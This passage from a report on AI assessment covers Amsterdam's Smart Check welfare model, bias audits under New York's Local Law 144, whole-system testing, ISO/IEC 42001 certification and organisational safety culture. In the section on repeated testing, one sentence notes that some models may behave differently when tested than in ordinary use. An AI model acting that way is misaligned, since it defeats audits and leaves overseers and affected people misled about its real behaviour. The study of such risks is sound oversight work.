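The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants who had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This nearly closed the nationality gap on the city's chosen measure but widened the gap on the last measure in the table. It also made the model treat full-time parents worse relative to other applicants. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable if groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

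By then the city had heard from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council was given an in-depth presentation in late 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, data, variables and checks for bias, followed by questions. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It considered using age to be discriminatory, objected to the lack of democratic control, and argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

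The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Its rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015) required it to consider the council's advice explicitly, but did not require it to follow that advice. Elected city councillors had even less influence, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time the people it flagged were actually investigated. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed.

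One reason for the extra investigations was that over half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The city reported more favourable results. It said that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrongly flagged applicants, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they did not, the city had no direct comparison to support its claim. The journalists' figures are more detailed and persuasive, but they come from tests the city ran for the journalists on its own data, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

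The project team wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Success or failure in Amsterdam

In one sense, the assessment worked, because the city looked for bias before launch, tried the model on a limited number of applicants and dropped it when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

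But the steps before the pilot had given false reassurance. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. Three outside or semi-independent bodies had approved the system, which then failed on both counts. Its good results on one year's applications did not carry over to the next year's. Cities that use such a model need to keep testing it after launch and give someone the authority to switch it off.

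Better bias tests would not have answered the council's main objection either, because a model could distribute needless investigations evenly and still cause too many. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that it had used every recommended tool and continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, wanted politicians to debate whether profiling applicants was justified, but staff had worked on the project for years by the time she heard of it. The assessment's clearest failure was that people who objected in principle had no power to refuse the project, and those with that power considered it last.

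Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because the city returned to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The council member Anke van der Vliet said that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to it was also a decision. The city would have learned more from its test of the caseworkers if someone had been required to act on the result.

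### Disagreement, representation and rights

People who share a culture still disagree, so a local expert's judgement may reflect only one local view. In the Singapore exercise, one prompt concerned a man from the Indian state of Bihar who was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as not regionally inclusive, but IMDA pointed out that many Indians look for a partner from their own region. Annotators had to label each response harmful or not harmful, which several found difficult. Japan's six participants were also not a cross-section of the country, since they came from two universities, a national research institute and two AI organisations (University of Tokyo, 2024).

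Assessors can have several people judge each answer and publish how the judges split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* goes further and treats preserving such disagreement as an end in itself. A vendor still has to decide what its product will do, but it would at least know from a five-to-four split that many users will object.

The people consulted about a system may also not represent those it affects. Amsterdam's council included welfare recipients and advocates, but Smart Check screened applicants, some of whom would never receive welfare. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional ever to support the project. The city abolished the council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the council was not working properly, and does not mention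 Smart Check.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the old council's successor. The city executive appoints the members and, again, only has to weigh their advice. Former members of the old council cannot join, which gives other people a turn but excludes those who remember Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) lets experts and volunteers join too, with at least six of up to twelve seats meant for clients or their organisations.

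These are good reasons to choose representatives more carefully, but officials who guess what affected people think are likely to do worse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision on benefits and getting a faster one from AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A municipality could use a similar survey to check whether its council's views are widely shared. Van de Bovenkamp and Vollaard suggest in *De democratische vertegenwoordiging van cliënten en patiënten bij de decentralisaties* that representation can help counter unequal participation, but they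 found little empirical research on how unelected representatives work in practice.

The most difficult objection concerns local norms that conflict with rights. If many people in a community think a wife should give up her job, local assessors might approve of a chatbot that tells her to. Yet local people often object to such norms themselves. In the Singapore exercise, a model answered an Indonesian prompt by advising a wife to put her family before her career. A participant flagged the answer, doubting that the advice was right even in the religious setting the prompt described.

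UNESCO treats human rights as a minimum that consultation cannot lower. Local people can help decide how a system should respect a right, but cannot vote to ignore it. This protects minorities from a hostile majority, though someone still has to interpret rights when they conflict, as equality and religious freedom can.

### What applicants might say about the shortlisting tool

The employer could invite twelve of last year's applicants, most of them rejected, and pay them for an afternoon. It would need to show them the application form, some sample scores and the cut-off at 250. A woman who finished school abroad might notice that the form has no place for her qualifications, so the software would treat her as having none. A man might explain that he left out two years of caring for his father because he considered it private. In both cases, the vendor's data would show only a gap.

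Applicants would not all oppose the tool. Someone who suspects that recruiters have rejected him for his surname might prefer software to a person. Another might accept an automated rejection if it came in two days instead of six weeks. Others might want a recruiter to read their application whatever its score.

The employer could also ask applicants whether they would let software score them if they were free to refuse. An applicant who refuses now gives up the chance of a job. The employer could instead have a recruiter read the application of anyone who asks. If 50 of the 900 applicants asked and each application took five minutes to read, the recruiter would need just over four hours.

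## Audits of the system

Panels and consulted applicants can suggest whom a tool might treat unfairly. Finding out whether it does, and how often, requires an auditor to examine what the tool has done.

### From scope to follow-up

An early model for this work is the internal audit framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites it in describing how a company's own auditors check source code, training data and model quality before the company decides whether to deploy a product. An external auditor can find the same faults after launch, but the harm may spread before the company can fix them.

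*AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) describes a procedure for auditors from outside the development team. Galdon Clavell wrote the paper for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, but the views are her own. An audit of the shortlisting tool based on this procedure would have seven steps.

The first step is to agree on the scope. Galdon Clavell has the auditor map the model, the whole technical system and the process around it separately. That process runs from the arrival of an application to the use of the decision. If the scope covers only the model, the auditor will miss the cut-off at 250. Auditors should also state what they left out. The researchers who audited pymetrics, for example, examined only one product because they could not get access to the others.

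The next step is to set a criterion. The employer might adopt a rule that no group's selection rate may fall below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Galdon Clavell lets auditors choose from many statistical definitions of fairness. It matters that they choose before they see the results, because an auditor who chooses afterwards can often find a definition that the tool satisfies. Amsterdam's four measures, for example, gave conflicting results about which group was worse off.

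The auditor then gathers evidence, using the model card to decide what to investigate. In this document, the developers describe the system's purpose, data, decision variables and known effects. For the shortlisting tool, the most useful evidence would be the 900 applications with their scores, the hiring records used to build the model, and interviews with the vendor's engineers and the recruiter.

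Tests come fourth. Galdon Clavell lists points at which bias can enter a system, from how the world produces data to how decisions change the world. The employer's old hiring records are near the start of that chain, and the recruiter who trusts the ranking without looking further is near the end. Because an inspector may not have time to examine every point, Galdon Clavell sets a minimum of defining the groups that need protection, testing the system's outputs, examining the training data and calculating some fairness measures.

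She also recommends an optional "adversarial audit" for high-risk systems, in which the auditor collects evidence without relying on the developer. The auditor might interview users or create fake profiles to see how the system treats them. This can reveal faults that appear only in real use and show whether the developer told the auditor the truth.

A finding should present the evidence alongside the criterion so that readers can see how far the system falls short. The organisation then has to respond. Galdon Clavell expects auditors to propose remedies and monitor them, which financial auditors do not do. This makes the audit more useful to the client, but auditors may later have to judge their own advice, which weakens their independence.

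Finally, someone has to check whether the remedy worked. Galdon Clavell wants every audit to produce a public report specifying how often to repeat the audit and which measures to use. A fuller internal report, with the problems and proposed fixes, can stay private. Reports from later audits must refer back to the first one.

### The checklist inside the audit

Galdon Clavell's document, subtitled "Checklist for AI Auditing", contains more than 100 questions, many of them tied to articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They include whether the organisation knows the system's false positive and false negative rates, and whether it has analysed how the system treats people who differ in sensitive characteristics. Many of the questions would fit easily into ALTAI.

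The questions work differently in an audit because someone other than the system's builder answers them. Each group of questions begins with an instruction to look for evidence. The auditor also records whether documents such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement exist, rather than whether a project manager considered writing them. The record includes a link to each document that exists and a justification for each one that does not.

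Even so, a large share of the questions concern whether a procedure exists or someone has documented a choice. An auditor who checked only the paperwork would do little more than complete ALTAI for the vendor.

Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and therefore does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Her list partly makes up for this with questions about whether the organisation compared AI with less intrusive alternatives and why it abandoned its previous method. But by the time an auditor asks them, the employer has already bought the tool.

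### A bias audit of the shortlisting tool

A bias audit compares a system's outcomes across groups. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who reach the shortlist, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. Suppose the 900 applicants and the 250 on the shortlist break down as follows.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
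|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Aged 50 or under | 700 | 220 | 31.4% | 1.00 |
| Over 50 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.48 |

The ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a law, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not prove that a tool is fair or unfair. The tool clears the threshold narrowly, since the ratio would have been 0.79 if three of the women's places had gone to men.

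The same applicants and shortlist give a far worse result when compared by age. Applicants over 50 were less than half as likely as the others to reach the shortlist. If the rates had been equal, about 56 of the 250 shortlisted applicants would have been over 50, but only 30 were.

Chance could explain the gap between men and women more easily than the age gap. If sex made no difference to selection, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still appear in about one batch of applicants in ten. If age made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed age gap would appear in fewer than one batch in 100,000. The impact ratio alone does not show how likely a gap is to arise by chance, and in a small group one or two decisions can change the ratio substantially.

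Auditors also need to look at combinations of characteristics. If the tool had shortlisted only 9 of 60 Black women, the rate for all women could still have been 25 per cent, and a table with separate rows for sex and ethnicity might not have shown the problem.

An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good trainees. A tool that chose 250 applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 but would be useless to the employer. The ratio also cannot show how often the tool rejects good applicants from each group, because the 650 rejected applicants never worked for the employer.

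The ratio also does not explain the gap. The model may penalise something that goes with age, such as the years since an applicant left school, or older applicants may have had less of the experience the employer wanted. An auditor with access to the model could take the 170 rejected applications from people over 50, change only the dates so that the applicants appear to be 30, and score them again. If many of them then moved above the cut-off, the dates would explain much of the gap. The same method could test the prediction that the tool marks down people with career breaks.

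### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the audit doesn't have to compare candidates by age. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses an automated tool. Candidates can ask for another selection method, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

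The first American case of algorithmic hiring bias to end in a settlement concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. The company, iTutorGroup, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Because Local Law 144 does not require audits to test for age bias, an audit that met all of its requirements could have missed the software's main fault.

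Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 for women complies as long as the employer publishes the figure and sends the notices. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone else has to enforce them.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this in three cases: when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that earlier drafts would have covered most automated hiring tools.

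The invented employer would clearly fall under the law, since it rejects 650 people based on the score alone. If it told the recruiter to glance at every application and count the score as one of several equally important factors, it could conclude that the law no longer applies, although the model is the same. Applicants may be better off if the recruiter really reads their applications, but they lose the audit and gain nothing if the recruiter simply follows the ranking. No outsider can tell which has happened.

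The employer makes this decision, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the employer discloses this.

### The search for published audits

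For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched in October and November 2023 for the audits that the law was meant to produce. Acting as a job seeker, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on two recruitment platforms. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers, which turned up two more audit reports.

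Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice for candidates, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the researchers found only 14 reports and 12 notices.

The students found no audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but the study does not show that these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, or may have still been looking for an auditor. A few may have sent notices only to job applicants, and the students did not apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

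The sample also came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It covers the law's first months, when employers and auditors were still learning. By November 2024 more audits were available. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every public audit they could find. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, which is still a small number for a city with so many employers.

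The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the Cornell study examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

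Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and the researchers argue that employers may fear a federal case or a private lawsuit more. A published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in either. This explanation fits the pattern but is an inference, because nobody outside the companies can count the audits they have withheld.

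The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when searching for audit reports, and confused the reports with diversity statements and financial audits. Applicants who did find a report would have struggled to use it. Few reports explained what an impact ratio was, and none gave the equivalent figures for human recruiters, so a woman who read that a tool's ratio was 0.83 could not know whether she would do better with a human recruiter.

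### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and at first it relied on complaints. This approach was unlikely to work well, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone whether the software required an audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, DCWP had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools.

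DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the rest of the Comptroller's findings. When auditors rang the city's information line to ask about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls were misrouted and never reached the department. DCWP had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

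DCWP and the Comptroller's office reviewed the same documents under the same law, but DCWP found 1 violation and the Comptroller's office found 17 potential violations. The Comptroller attributed the gap to DCWP's failure to follow its own procedures. Its staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A closer review might rule out some of the 17, but it is hard to believe that 16 of them would be ruled out.

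The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the federal level. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring tools.

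### Bad audits and missing audits

Some of the problems in New York were failures of auditing. The reports left out 20 per cent of impact ratios because the groups were too small. The rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which for the invented employer would mean any group of 17 or fewer. The exception is statistically sound, since a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable, but most of the omitted ratios concerned Indigenous groups, who may therefore never appear in any employer's audit. One report gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

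Employers may also pool their data with other companies that use the same vendor's model. This makes small groups larger, which helps with missing ratios. But better results at other companies can hide a tool's poor performance for one employer's applicants.

Better auditors could deal with some of these faults, for example by combining several years of data for a small group or reporting an employer's own figures beside the pooled ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, treat data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups as open problems for any city that copies the law. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that developed software to automate these audits, so they have both direct experience of the difficulties and a commercial interest in automated audits.

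Better auditing techniques would not have produced any more reports from employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. This is a failure of legal scope, as is the omission of age from the required comparisons, which a legislature could correct in one sentence. Most of these companies may never have conducted an audit, so the low number of published audits is not evidence that bias audits do not work.

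*Null Compliance* proposes that laws define the tools by what they produce, covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. It also suggests a public repository for the reports and a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one.

The minimum ratio is the riskiest of these ideas. As the shortlisting example shows, an employer can cross 0.8 by changing three places on the shortlist, without correcting whatever caused the gap. A minimum would also give employers with poor results another reason to claim that the law does not cover them. It would make sense only once employers no longer decide for themselves whether they are covered.

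### Faults between the parts

Even an honest audit of a tool that is clearly within the law can miss a great deal, because auditors often test components one at a time, and components that pass separately can fail together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots were not adequately trained to handle the errors that followed. The software, aircraft and crew formed one system, so checking each separately was not enough.

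The shortlisting tool could fail in a similar way, though less dramatically. One program might read applications and another might score them. If an applicant writes "present" as the end date of a job, the first program leaves the field blank because "present" is not a date, and the second treats a blank end date as a job that never began. Each program meets its specification and would pass its own tests, but together they leave out the current job of any applicant who writes "present".

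According to the review, such faults can arise between components, as in this example, or between a system and the people and institutions around it. They can also arise between two separate AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patients' records and a second model uses the summaries to predict the patients' risk of illness.

The third kind is the least examined. General-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together accounted for less than 30 per cent of the 58 documents in the review. Auditors who considered them usually assessed the supplier's model and the finished product separately, and the companies responsible for them seldom worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Even an audit that claims to cover a whole system may cover only part of it. One set of researchers said they had audited systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only the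 accuracy of the models.

The review searched for literature in late 2024, so it does not cover the most recent practice. It also relied mainly on academic databases and may have missed unpublished company practices. Still, its findings agree with another count it cites, in which over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and 3 per cent to the full system.

Aerospace auditors follow the principle that system-level faults require testing the whole system. For the employer, this would mean submitting complete test applications through the web form and following them to the recruiter's screen. This takes longer than testing the scoring formula and requires cooperation from both the employer and the vendor.

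### After the test

An audit describes a system at one moment. In New York a bias audit remains valid for a year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. During that year the vendor may retrain its model on new hiring records, or the employer may advertise in different places and attract different applicants, which shifts selection rates even though the software is the same.

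A change may also come from a company that neither of them controls. If the vendor uses another company's language model to summarise applications, that company can alter the scores overnight by updating the model. The *Weakest Link* review cites researchers who have measured how changes by a model's supplier affect the products built on it. It also describes how the Argentine financial company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

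Annual audits are too infrequent for software that changes every month. It would be more sensible to repeat the main tests after every significant change and to monitor selection rates between audits, which takes little work once someone has written the code. Someone still has to decide which changes are significant, and the vendor may not know about changes its suppliers make.

Some models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so good results in an audit do not guarantee good behaviour afterwards.

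### Why audits are still worth doing

Despite these faults, audits produce evidence that other people can check. The Comptroller could show that DCWP had overlooked problems only because the 32 audits were public and his staff could reread them. Anyone can recalculate the impact ratios in the shortlisting example from four pairs of numbers. Nobody can check a panel's judgement that a project is acceptable, or a team's statement that it considered fairness, in this way.

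Outsiders can also audit a system whose owner would rather not discuss it. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a system used in American courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited it and reported systematic bias against defendants of colour. Incidents like this led to wider demands for auditing.

Organisations sometimes act on what they learn. Amazon abandoned its hiring algorithm after an internal review, and Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its pilot. In the Cornell study, one employer said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to have an effect by making companies measure their tools and consider whether they need them.

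These cases don't show how often audits lead to change, since companies that ignore a bad result rarely announce it. Stopping use of a system may also return applicants to human judgement, as it did in Amsterdam, and Local Law 144 does not require audits of human judgement.

Suppose the test with altered dates shows that the invented employer's model lowers applicants' scores based on the number of years since they left school. The clear next step is for the vendor to remove that variable and score the same 900 applications again. If 50 of the 250 people on the new shortlist are over 50, their selection rate is 25 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for the others, and the impact ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.88. The auditor should then recalculate the ratios for sex and ethnicity, because in Amsterdam a correction for one group made the results worse for another.

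## Assessing the organisation behind the system

An audit can show that the shortlisting tool picks applicants over 50 at half the rate of younger ones, but not why the vendor sold it in that state or why nobody at the employer noticed. To find out, an assessor has to examine both organisations. The findings will also apply to later products, because the vendor will probably build its next model with the same managers, deadlines and habits.

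### What investigators found after the loss of Columbia

Accident investigators in aviation, spaceflight and heavy industry have long examined the organisation as well as the part that broke. They have often found that somebody had noticed the danger, but managers under pressure to keep production going had not acted on the warning. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a clear example.

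The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere. Besides explaining this physical cause, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted much of its report to how NASA, the American space agency, had dealt with falling foam over the years.

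The space shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to hit it, but foam had hit it on many flights. With every safe landing, managers became more inclined to treat the damage as a routine repair. After engineers saw film of the strike on Columbia, they made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but never got any. Managers should have required proof that the shuttle was safe, but in effect they expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. One engineer drafted an email that recalled NASA's posters, which told staff "If it's not safe, say so", but he never sent it.

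NASA was also in a hurry. It had promised to finish a stage of the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It also saw similarities with the Challenger disaster of 1986. After that accident, NASA had redesigned a faulty joint but kept many of the habits that had led managers to discount warnings about it.

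Inquiries like this work backwards from a disaster, so they can make the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. They also cannot show how many organisations ignore similar warnings and never have an accident. They are good evidence that an organisation's habits can defeat its safety rules, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

### How to measure a safety culture

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report and act on danger. Nuclear safety experts popularised the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. An organisation can have good safety rules and a poor safety culture, as NASA did. Assessors usually measure culture in four ways, and each misses something.

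The cheapest way to assess an organisation is a staff survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, describes good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But a company-wide percentage can hide fear among the staff whose concerns matter most. If 20 of a company's 1,000 employees test models for danger, all 20 could be afraid to raise concerns while 98 per cent of staff report no fear.

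Interviews let an assessor ask when someone last objected to a decision and what happened next. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out, however, that staff may censor themselves if everyone gains from a launch or a higher company valuation, or if they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends private interviews and a clear explanation of what those agreements allow staff to say.

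Assessors can also read records of incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The number of reports is hard to interpret. A company that recorded 200 near misses last year may be more dangerous than one that recorded two, or its staff may be more honest. Checking how long managers took to act on each report is more useful. Assessors also need to know what a company counts. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had treated declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls, and were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

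Finally, an assessor can find out who has the power to stop work, and whether anyone has used it. This is not always clear, even at the largest AI companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. If nobody has used the power to stop work for years, staff may have had no reason to use it, or they may have been afraid to.

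### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification is a more formal way to assess an organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI.

The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then set up a procedure for assessing risks, including how its systems could affect people, and choose controls to reduce those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation can leave some out if it justifies this in a statement of applicability. It must also train staff, keep records, audit itself, have senior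 managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

An outside certifier then visits in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews some of the staff and examines a sample of records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. For example, the auditor might pick three of the vendor's twelve products and ask to see the impact assessment for each. The organisation must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year to check a smaller sample.

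A buyer can learn little from this about a particular model. The auditor may not have sampled it, or the organisation may have left that product line outside the scope. Even for a sampled model, the standard sets no minimum for accuracy or fairness, because each organisation decides which risks it will accept. For example, a vendor's procedure might require staff to compare selection rates for men and women before each release. If they do this and file the results, the auditor has evidence that the procedure works. But the procedure does not require staff to compare rates by age, so the vendor could hold a valid certificate while selling a tool that rejects older applicants.

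A certificate is of some use to the employer because it shows that the vendor has named people responsible for AI risks and that someone from outside has checked some of its records. The employer should still ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, which are more informative than the certificate.

### AstraZeneca's audit against its own principles

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, give a rare inside view of an organisational audit. For 12 months they followed AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company then employing about 76,000 people, as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. The audit criterion was a set of principles the company had published in November 2020, covering privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight.

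The company hired a professional services firm, which the researchers had agreed not to name, for a 14-week audit in late 2021. The auditors examined how the company governed AI overall, then looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not review code or datasets or test any models. One employee said of the questions about documentation, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

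The auditors asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. One auditor said the best information came from listening to the answers and following up. Mökander and Floridi agree that discussions between the auditors and the company's experts were the most fruitful. This approach makes superficial compliance harder than a yes-or-no form would, but it also makes the result depend more on the auditor. A different firm might have pursued different answers.

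Deciding what to audit was difficult because the company had no agreed definition of AI for this purpose. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would hide risks, while some managers and statisticians thought a broad one would add bureaucracy to well-established work. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled the matter with examples. An ordinary statistical test during data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that helped assign patients to different groups in a clinical trial was in scope.

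These examples helped staff to classify their own projects but did not produce a complete list of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose projects for the in-depth reviews. This is a serious weakness, because a manager could offer a well-run project and not mention a badly run one. Mökander and Floridi do not report that anyone did so.

The company also struggled to apply the same standards everywhere. Its business areas operate independently, and their staff understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought mainly of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risk. So two areas could both rate a project "medium risk" and mean different things. Mökander and Floridi suggest using uniform procedures to check compliance with the law, and adapting open-ended risk reviews to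 each area. Adapted reviews would suit the staff, but managers would have to be careful when comparing ratings across the company.

Software from other companies was also hard to assess. When asked about the training data for one system, an employee replied that the partner company had it and that attempts to get access had failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if an organisation examines only the systems it builds, its staff may outsource the sensitive ones. They recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing rules for buying software.

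The audit took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year, though Mökander and Floridi call it "relatively light-touch". In addition, about four full-time staff coordinated AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up ways to follow them. But one participant worried about how much attention went into the audit event, and even while it was under way, people in some parts of the company had not heard of the document that explained the principles.

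The study does not show whether any AI system became safer or fairer, because Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure this. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and its employees co-wrote *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion study of the company. Both studies benefit from unusually good access to the company. The first gives prominence to the company's problems, which makes it more credible, though an independent team might have found others.

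### Whether AI teams feel free to criticise their own work

An auditor who reads only official documents may miss much of the fairness work that staff do. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Where companies gave little time or reward for fairness work, practitioners often attached it to something their colleagues already had to do, such as a privacy assessment, though they worried that this would compromise the work. One engineer used spare time to write materials to teach colleagues about fairness.

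Such efforts are admirable, but they can end when one person changes jobs. An assessor should therefore find out whose job it is to test for fairness and what happens when that person is away. All 23 participants had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles, so conditions may be worse in companies where nobody has tried.

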